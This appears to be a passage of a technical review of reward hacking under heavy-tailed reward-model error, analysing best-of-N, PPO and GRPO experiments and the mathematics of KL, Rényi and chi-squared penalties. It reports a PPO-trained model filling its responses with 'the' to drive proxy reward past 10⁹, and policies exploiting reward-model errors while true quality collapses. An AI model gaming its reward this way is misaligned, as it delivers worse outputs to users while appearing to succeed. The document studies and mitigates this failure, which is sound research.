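| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9,400 | 350,000 |

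By this point, the scores of roughly half the winners come mainly from error, so V should start to fall somewhat earlier, as it did in the simulation.

V declines in the simulation but does not reach its predicted limit. Theorem 5 predicts that V returns to its base mean, here zero, under threshold selection with subexponential error. For the lognormal error in the table and normal utility, the expected V at N = 65,536 is still about 0.6, three standard errors above zero with 100 trials. The theorem does not cover lognormal error with t-distributed utility, because a power-law utility has a heavier tail than a lognormal error. In that case V would eventually rise again, but only after N reached about 10⁶³.

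Gui and colleagues ran a larger set of simulations with 20,000 candidate sets per setting, but only up to N = 512. Their main series used uniformly distributed utility and six levels of correlation between utility and proxy reward. Normal and Laplace error never produced a downturn. Student t error with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced one at all six correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom, V was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it eventually returns to the mean for every Student t error. The return is slower with more degrees of freedom, ν, because the remaining gap shrinks roughly as N^(−1/ν). At N = 512 this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. The simulations did not include lognormal or Weibull error.

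A rise and fall is not proof of heavy tails, however, because Gaussian errors with unequal variances can produce one too. For incorrect answers with a lower mean score but a larger standard deviation, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* estimates that the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

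where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and incorrect (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this is about 260, well within the range where Kwa and colleagues found their peaks. The reward model in this example would still prefer the correct answer in 73% of pairs. In simulations with known error distributions the cause of a downturn is clear, but with a learned reward model it could be either of these.

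### A PPO run with an added error

Kwa and colleagues also trained the language model Pythia 1B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A reward model based on Pythia 1B supplied the true utility V. The error X was a heavy-tailed function of the number of times a response used the word "the", and the proxy reward was V + X. Both V and X are known exactly in this design, which is never the case for human preferences.

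The team used the default prompts of the training library OpenRLHF, limited responses to 256 tokens and did not clip the rewards. The library adjusted β during training to steer the KL divergence toward a target of 0.5.

Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that contained "the" more often than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. The error must grow very steeply with the number of times "the" appears to reach such values within 256 tokens. If the error were a power of that count, the exponent would have to be above 3.7.

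The run shows that ordinary training can find and exploit such an error, at least when the error rewards something that is easy to increase gradually, such as the use of a common word. A response with a few extra uses of "the" already scores better, so training does not have to find an extreme output by chance.

The run is weaker evidence on whether the KL target failed to protect utility. Kwa and colleagues do not report the KL divergence the policy reached or how V changed during training, and their only evidence on quality is two sample responses. A target also works only if β can keep up with the reward. The rule that Ziegler and colleagues used changes β by at most 2% per step, so β needs about 930 steps to grow by a factor of 10⁸. The text may therefore have degenerated while the divergence was far above its target. Kwa and colleagues warn that the outcome depends on the training settings,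 that clipping would have prevented it, and that the run does not show that catastrophic Goodhart is inevitable under heavy-tailed error.

### GRPO with power-transformed rewards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Generalization for RLHF and SGLD*, compared KL and Rényi penalties on heavy-tailed rewards. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

(1/(α − 1)) log E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

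It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and a larger α gives more weight to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor.

Zhang and colleagues started from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on dialogues, and trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, here four, and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. The proxy reward came from a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. A stronger reward model with 1.7 billion parameters scored the responses for evaluation only. They call its score the "gold reward", but it also comes from a learned model, which has its own errors.

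To make the rewards heavy-tailed, they recalibrated the proxy score using its mean and spread over the starting model's responses to 256 prompts. They then raised its absolute value to the power κ and restored the sign. They used κ = 1, which leaves the score unchanged, and κ = 6, 8 and 10. If the original score is Gaussian, the last three powers give Weibull-type tails with shapes 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Each run lasted up to 1,500 steps, with an evaluation every 10 steps on 128 held-out prompts. The penalty coefficient β was 1 throughout.

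With a KL penalty and κ above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the evaluator's score rose and then collapsed. The gap between the two became clearer as κ increased. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the evaluator's score typically rose and then leveled off. Zhang and colleagues compare the penalties by the shapes of the curves and do not quantify the collapse.

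The transform never changes which of two responses scores higher. Gui and colleagues note that best-of-N selection depends only on the ranks of the scores, so it would choose the same response at every κ. However, the transform does change how much a policy gains by moving from a good score to an extreme one. The collapse suggests that the original reward model already gave some of its highest scores to responses that the evaluator rated poorly, and that a larger κ moved the policy toward them.

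### Whether β = 1 gives a fair comparison

Recalibration puts the original scores on a common scale, but the team applied the power afterwards, so the transformed rewards are on very different scales. In the next table, the recalibrated scores are assumed to be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| κ | Reward for a score of 2 | Reward for a score of 3 | Standard deviation of the reward | β = 1 divided by that standard deviation |
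|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 102 | 0.0098 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 1,424 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 25,588 | 0.00004 |

Relative to the spread of the reward, the penalty at κ = 8 is about 1,400 times weaker than at κ = 1. A policy that produces only responses with scores above 3 has a KL divergence of 6.6 nats. At κ = 8, its penalty is 6.6 and its reward is above 6,561. The penalty would be just as negligible for a Gaussian reward multiplied by 1,400, even though that reward is light-tailed. Comparing κ = 1 with κ = 8 at the same β therefore mixes the effect of a heavier tail with that of a much weaker penalty.

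Two further sets of runs would separate these effects. One would divide the transformed rewards by their standard deviation, and the other would keep κ = 1 and divide β by the same factor. In theory, the heavy tail should still matter in the first set. With κ = 8 and rewards rescaled this way, the reward for a score exceeds the KL penalty for always scoring above it once the score passes about 3.2, which roughly one response in 1,400 does. For untransformed Gaussian scores with β = 1, the reward never exceeds that penalty.

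GRPO may reduce the scale problem. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four, no response can then be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, however large its reward. For example, scores of 2, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 become 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07 at κ = 1. At κ = 8, the best response gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The transform then mainly erases the differences among ordinary responses, so the extreme one determines the update. Zhang and colleagues describe their training signal only as group-relative. If their runs divided by the standard deviation, their explanation that huge rewards dominate the updates would hold within each group of four but not across groups.

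Comparing KL and Rényi penalties at the same κ avoids the change in reward scale, but using the same β does not make the two penalties equally strong. The Rényi divergence of a policy never falls as α rises, so a Rényi penalty with α > 1 is at least as large as the KL penalty for the same policy. If training raises the total probability of some set of responses from 0.0001 to 0.01 and leaves the relative odds within and outside the set unchanged, the KL divergence is 0.036 nats and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 0.68, about 19 times as large. Part of the steadier behavior could therefore come from a stronger penalty, which a larger β might also provide under KL. Tuning β separately for each divergence, or comparing policies that have reached the same proxy reward, would test this.

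The optimum of the penalized objective does not explain the steadier behavior either. A policy that keeps only responses above a threshold raises the probability of each by the same factor, so its Rényi divergence equals its KL divergence at every order. The policy that always scores above 3 therefore has a divergence of 6.6 nats under every penalty in the study. At κ = 8 and β = 1, its enormous reward outweighs the penalty under both Rényi and KL. The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove for Rényi divergence assumes a fixed limit on the divergence, but their runs used a fixed β. The difference between their curves must come from the path that training took, and a Rényi penalty does resist the early stages in which a few rare responses become much more common.

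To confirm that the transform had made the tails heavier, they compared averages of exp(tr) over samples of rewards r. With the KL penalty and κ = 8, the average at t = −0.4 was about 5.8 million, compared with 1.80 for the original scores. Because t is negative, these averages measure the harmless lower tail. The power transform treats both tails alike, so the upper tail of a symmetric score would grow too, but these figures do not measure it. The logarithm of the average had a slope of −47.5 at t = −0.4, which means that transformed rewards near −47.5 dominated the average. The eighth power had produced those rewards from fairly ordinary original scores of about −1.6.

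### Added Weibull noise

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with heavy-tailed Weibull noise added to the proxy reward, to check that their results did not depend on the power transform. The noise had shape 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and they subtracted its mean. They set its scale to the estimated standard error of the reward. At shape 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation about 1,900 times its scale, and 93% of draws are negative because a few very large positive draws balance them.

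In runs with Rényi penalties of order 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the evaluator's score typically rose and leveled off at all four shapes, and it increased steadily with the proxy reward. The paper's main text describes KL as unstable under both constructions, but the appendix lists no KL run with Weibull noise. The results therefore show that training under Rényi penalties tolerated the noise, but not that training under KL would have failed.

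The noise also differs from the errors that cause catastrophic Goodhart. Because its mean is subtracted, it leaves the expected reward of each response unchanged, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If each scoring draws fresh noise, the noise averages out, and the best policy under a KL penalty is the same as it would be without the noise. It can still make the updates erratic, so the runs test how well training works with occasional extreme rewards, but not whether a policy learns to exploit lasting errors.

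### Pressure on a reward model

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the reward formula unchanged and deliberately applied optimization pressure to a fixed reward model, so that any extreme scores would come from weaknesses in the model itself. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, again with β = 1, and monitored quality with a separate reward model that did not affect training.

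The scores had a heavier upper tail under KL than under the Rényi penalties, and the tail was lightest at order 4. The monitoring model's score rose at first under both kinds of penalty, then fell under KL and leveled off under the Rényi penalties. This experiment is closer to the practical concern than the earlier ones because the large errors came from a trained reward model.

This evidence for the theory is still indirect, because the theorems concern the tail of the error under the base policy, while these scores were collected during training. A policy that has moved partway toward a group of very high-scoring outputs will produce a mixture of ordinary and extreme scores, which can look heavy-tailed even if the base policy's scores are light-tailed. The heavier tail under KL may therefore be a result of the exploitation rather than its cause. The question about equal values of β also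 applies here.

### Selection with unaltered reward models

Experiments that alter neither the reward model nor the conditions of use give a better idea of how often extreme scores mislead. Gui and colleagues examined a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. The responses covered five kinds of task with checkable answers. Across 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, failures among the top-scoring responses were rare, and all were in code generation.

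They also generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. No reward model showed a statistically supported downturn in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. One did when given only the answer on the harder benchmark, MATH-500. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). When the researchers kept the usual format but masked the question, the drop was 0.8 points and no longer statistically significant. The unusual input format therefore seems to have contributed to the larger drop, along with the missing question.

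These results cover only small values of N. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the highest-scoring fraction δ of responses changes expected utility at budget N by at most about Nδ times the range of utility. A fault in the top one in 10,000 responses, however severe, could therefore change accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points at N = 32. Reinforcement learning can reach much rarer outputs, but the researchers added the heavy-tailed error by hand in the PPO run and most of the GRPO runs. Those runs demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

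## Penalties for which finite moments are enough

If an error has finite moments of every order, a limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 bounds the error's expected value. For lognormal errors and Weibull errors with shape below 1, the expected value can grow without bound under a KL penalty, but not under such a Rényi limit. However, the bound can be too large to be useful when the order of the divergence is close to 1.

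### Hölder's inequality

Let L = P/Q be the factor by which the trained policy multiplies each output's base probability. The expected error under P is the average of LX under Q. For any α above 1, let q = α/(α − 1). Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by averages of powers of its factors, gives

E_P|X| ≤ (E_Q[L^α])^(1/α) (E_Q|X|^q)^(1/q).

The first factor equals exp(D_α/q) by the definition of the Rényi divergence D_α, so a limit on D_α bounds the expected error whenever X has a finite moment of order q.

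For α = 2, q is also 2, so a finite variance is enough. This case has a sharper form in terms of the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_Q[(L − 1)²], which equals exp(D₂) − 1. Since L − 1 averages zero under Q, the change in the mean of X is the average of (L − 1)(X − μ), where μ is the mean of X under Q. If X has standard deviation s, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E_P[X] − E_Q[X]| ≤ s√χ².

This is the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound, which Agrawal and Horel derive from their general theory. A standard lognormal error has a standard deviation of 2.16, so a policy with χ² = 0.01 can change the expected error by at most 0.22.

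As α falls toward 1, q grows without limit. An error with finite moments of every order passes the test at every α above 1, but no finite moment is enough in the limit α = 1, where the penalty is KL. A Pareto error with index 3 has finite moments only below order 3, so it passes only for α above 1.5.

The threshold policies that defeat the KL penalty show the difference. For Weibull scores with shape ½, each policy in the table assigns a total probability of 1/t to scores above t and raises the mean by 1.0 to 1.2.

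| Threshold t | KL divergence | Rényi, order 1.1 | Rényi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.061 | 1.2 |
| 10⁴ | 0.0090 | 6.3 | 82 |
| 10⁶ | 0.00099 | 848 | 972 |

The KL divergence falls as the high scores become rarer, while both Rényi divergences rise.

### Orders close to 1

The second factor in Hölder's inequality is a constant that depends on the error and the order q. For a lognormal error with μ = 0, it is exp(qσ²/2).

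| Order α | Moment required | Constant, Weibull with shape ½ | Constant, lognormal with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2nd | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 11th | 82 | 245 |
| 1.01 | 101st | 5,700 | about 10²² |

The large constants partly reflect how far a policy can actually raise the expected error. Suppose the errors are standard lognormal and the limit is 1 nat. At order 2, the expected error can rise by at most 2.8. At order 1.1, a policy that produces errors above 60,000 about once in 2,600 outputs stays within the limit and raises the expected error by about 26. At order 1.01, a similar policy can raise it by about 10²⁰, though only through outputs far too rare to observe.

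Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, explain why the step from Rényi divergence of order 1.01 to KL still matters. They study the highest expected loss among all models within a fixed divergence of a reference model, a finance problem with the same mathematics. Rényi divergence tends to KL as its order falls to 1, but only for distributions whose Rényi divergence is finite at some order above 1. For example, the Pareto distribution with density 1/u² has a finite KL divergence from the Weibull with shape ½, but its Rényi divergence from that Weibull is infinite at every order above 1.

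Their results also describe which tails a Rényi limit allows. Around a lognormal with parameter σ, it allows other lognormals whose logarithm has variance below qσ², but no power laws. At order 1.1 and σ = 1, that variance can approach 11. A lognormal whose logarithm has variance 11 has a mean of exp(5.5), about 245, the same as the constant in the table.

Kruse and colleagues consider this too restrictive for lognormal risks, because an analyst can rarely rule out a power law with limited data. For a penalty on a policy, excluding power laws is an advantage, because the aim is to keep the policy away from such distributions, and no one has to judge whether they are plausible.

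### A limit is not the same as a fixed coefficient

A limit on the order-2 Rényi divergence allows the same policies as a suitable limit on χ², because D₂ = log(1 + χ²). More generally, *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures* (2012) notes that the polynomial divergence, which averages a power of L, is a strictly increasing function of the Rényi divergence, so minimizing one also minimizes the other.

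The equivalence breaks down when a developer subtracts β times the divergence from the reward. With a chi-squared penalty, the objective is at most

μ + s√χ² − βχ² ≤ μ + s²/(4β),

where μ and s are now the mean and standard deviation of the proxy reward. Finite variance is therefore enough at every β. For Weibull rewards with shape ½ and β = 10, the maximum is 2.5. The policy that multiplies the probability of each output with reward u by 1 + (u − 2)/20 attains it.

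With a Rényi penalty, the objective for the same rewards has no maximum at any β or order. If a policy produces only outputs above a threshold, its Rényi divergence equals its KL divergence at every order, so this penalty fails too. The logarithm in the Rényi divergence makes the penalty grow too slowly to offset the reward. Finite moments are enough when the Rényi divergence has a fixed limit, but using a fixed coefficient requires a penalty without the logarithm, such as χ².

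### The condition for other divergences

KL and chi-squared are both f-divergences, which have the form D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(L)] for a convex function f with its minimum of zero at L = 1. The condition on the error involves the convex conjugate of f, defined as

f*(y) = sup { xy − f(x) },

where x ranges over all nonnegative numbers. Agrawal and Horel prove that, if f grows faster than linearly, a limit on D_f bounds the change in the mean of X in both directions exactly when the average of f*(t|X|) under Q is finite for some t above zero. The possible change then also tends to zero as the divergence does.

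One direction has a short proof. By the definition of f*, xy is at most f(x) + f*(y). Setting x = L and y = t|X| and averaging over Q gives

t E_P|X| ≤ D_f(P‖Q) + E_Q[f*(t|X|)].

| Growth of f(x) at large x | Growth of f*(y) at large y | Condition on the error |
|---|---|---|
| x (total variation distance) | infinite beyond some y | bounded |
| x log x (KL) | exp(y) | MGF finite on an interval around zero |
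| x(log x)^(1/k), with k below 1 | roughly exp(y^k) | average of exp((t\|X\|)^k) finite for some t > 0 |
| x^α | y^(α/(α−1)) | finite moment of order α/(α−1) |
| x² (chi-squared) | y² | finite variance |

The third row shows that a small change to KL makes it work for Weibull errors. If a policy makes an output x times as likely, the penalty each time it produces that output is roughly f(x)/x, which is log x for KL. A Weibull error with shape k that occurs once in x outputs has a size of about (log x)^(1/k). When k is below 1, this size exceeds any multiple of log x once x is large enough. Raising the logarithm to the power 1/k makes the penalty grow as fast as the error.

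Kruse and colleagues build divergences on the same principle, with a slightly larger penalty. For a Weibull reference model, f grows like x(log x)^(p/k) with p above 1. For a lognormal, it grows like x exp(pσ√(2 log x)), which is faster than x times any power of log x but slower than x^α for any α above 1. The highest expected loss is then finite for both reference models, even though the models within the limit include some power laws. But the developer has to know the shape of the tail to choose f, whereas χ² requires only a finite variance.

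### Weibull rewards under a Rényi limit

Hölder's bound grows exponentially with the permitted divergence. For sub-Weibull rewards, Theorem 5.2 of Zhang and colleagues gives a bound that grows only as a power. Let C be a scale at which the average of exp((|U − μ|/C)^k) is at most 2. Then for every policy P,

E_P[U] − μ ≤ C(2^(1/k) (D_α(P‖Q) + c)^(1/k) + 2),

where c depends only on α and k. At a large budget, the reward therefore grows at most like the budget to the power 1/k. That exponent cannot be lower, because a policy that always scores above T has a divergence of T^k for Weibull scores. With shape ½, a budget of 10 nats is enough to score above 100 every time.

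The theorem is of little use for small budgets, since its bound stays positive when the divergence is zero. The constant c also grows at least as fast as 1/(α − 1) as α approaches 1. For shape ½, c is at least 1.3 at order 2 and 131 at order 1.01. Lognormal rewards are not sub-Weibull for any shape, so only Hölder's bound applies to them.

Zhang and colleagues also find the best policy within the limit. Unless the budget is large enough to produce only top-scoring outputs, the policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to

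(U − t)^(1/(α−1))

if U is above a threshold t, and by zero otherwise. At order 2 the factor is linear in the reward, and at order 1.1 it is a tenth power. Multiplying the factor by U and averaging gives an expression whose highest power of U is α/(α − 1), which is why that moment has to be finite. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation at t with limiting the influence of extreme rewards, but it removes only low-scoring outputs. The protection comes from replacing an exponential factor with a power.

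### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection keeps the expected reward finite without any penalty. An output can be selected only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The factor L therefore never exceeds n, and the expected value of a nonnegative error is at most n times its base mean.

It follows that the Rényi divergence of best-of-n is at most log n at every order. Zhang and colleagues give the tighter bound

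D_α ≤ log(n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1))/(α − 1),

which for n = 1,000 and order 2 is 6.2 nats, compared with 5.9 for KL. Mroueh obtains bounds of this kind for every f-divergence by reducing the problem to the largest of n exponential variables.

Combining the Rényi bound with Theorem 5.2 gives Theorem 5.3 of Zhang and colleagues, in which the reward grows at most like (log n)^(1/k). For lognormal errors with μ = 0, Hölder's inequality gives a bound of exp((log n)/q + qσ²/2) for every q above 1. Choosing q = √(2 log n)/σ, once n is large enough for this to exceed 1, reduces the bound to

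exp(σ√(2 log n)).

This grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n. The table gives the expected error when the selector picks the largest of n errors. It also gives the highest expected error possible for any policy with L at most n, which a policy reaches by producing only the top 1/n of outputs.

| n | Weibull with shape ½: best-of-n | Highest possible | Lognormal with σ = 1: best-of-n | Highest possible |
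|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58 | 64 | 27 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 209 | 220 | 134 | 144 |

Best-of-n comes close to the limit in each case, so it is safe only in the sense that n restricts how far it can go. Training a model to imitate the winners and then selecting again would multiply the permitted factors, so two rounds with n = 1,000 would be equivalent to one round with n = 1,000,000.

### Clipping and log transforms

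A developer can also keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Clipping the reward bounds it, but the cap has to be low enough. With standard lognormal rewards and β = 10, the optimal policy reaches the cap about 4% of the time if the cap is 100, but almost always if it is 1,000.

For nonnegative rewards, replacing U with log(1 + U) turns the condition on the MGF into a condition on a moment. The average of exp(log(1 + U)/β) equals the average of (1 + U)^(1/β), so the penalized objective has a maximum whenever U has a finite moment of order 1/β. Lognormal and Weibull rewards meet this condition at every β. The optimal policy then reweights outputs by a power of 1 + U, much as the optimal policy under a Rényi limit does.

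Clipping or log-transforming the reward does harm when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns have heavy tails, so an agent with a clipped reward has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. A log transform has a similar effect. A 1% chance of earning 10,000 is worth 100 on average, twice as much as a certain 50, but after the transform it averages 0.09, compared with 3.9 for the certain 50. In other settings the change does little harm. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1.

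### What a bounded error means for true utility

The chi-squared bound gives a way to check whether true utility V has improved. Since V = U − X, the bound implies that expected V has risen whenever the proxy reward U has risen by more than s√χ², where s is the standard deviation of the error X. A bound on the error or on the proxy reward does not by itself guarantee such a gain.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a version that uses the correlation r between U and V under the base policy, which it assumes is positive. Write ΔU and ΔV for the changes in the two means, each in units of its own standard deviation. Then

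ΔV ≥ (ΔU − √(1 − r²) √χ²)/r.

This holds because, once U and V are standardized, U equals rV plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder with variance 1, and the chi-squared bound limits the change in the remainder's mean to √χ². Finite variances are enough, and the errors can be as dependent on V as the correlation allows.

With r = 0.6 and χ² = 0.25, the guarantee holds only if the proxy reward rises by more than 0.4 standard deviations, out of a possible 0.5 for any policy at that divergence. According to the paper, optimizing the lower bound need not produce a gain, but a positive value proves that one has occurred. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

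The outlook is better for small changes if the proxy reward has a lower limit. A policy can then multiply each output's probability by 1 + c(U − μ)/s, where s is the standard deviation of U and c is small enough to keep every factor nonnegative. This changes V by exactly cr standard deviations, which is a gain if r is positive and, however light the error's tail, a loss if r is negative.

Even a bounded error can do harm farther from the base policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the true and modeled rewards lie in a fixed range and that the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε under the base policy. They prove that best-of-N can lose true reward once N is too large. They also show that for any method of choosing a response, there is a case where some other policy does better by at least ¼ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is that policy's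 divergence from the base policy. The chi-squared bound on error has the same form, so a better method could improve only the constant.

Their alternative approximates a chi-squared penalty by accepting or rejecting sampled responses, and its guarantee does not worsen as N grows. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's did not decline.

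Training experiments in *Correlated Proxies* also favor chi-squared over KL, though only slightly for a language model. The researchers tuned the coefficient separately for each penalty and compared median true reward over five random seeds. When the penalty applied to the states and actions that a policy reaches, chi-squared did better in all four simulated environments, including traffic control and glucose monitoring. For the language model, with a larger reward model standing in for true utility, the scores were 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The KL scores had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, so the difference may be due to chance.
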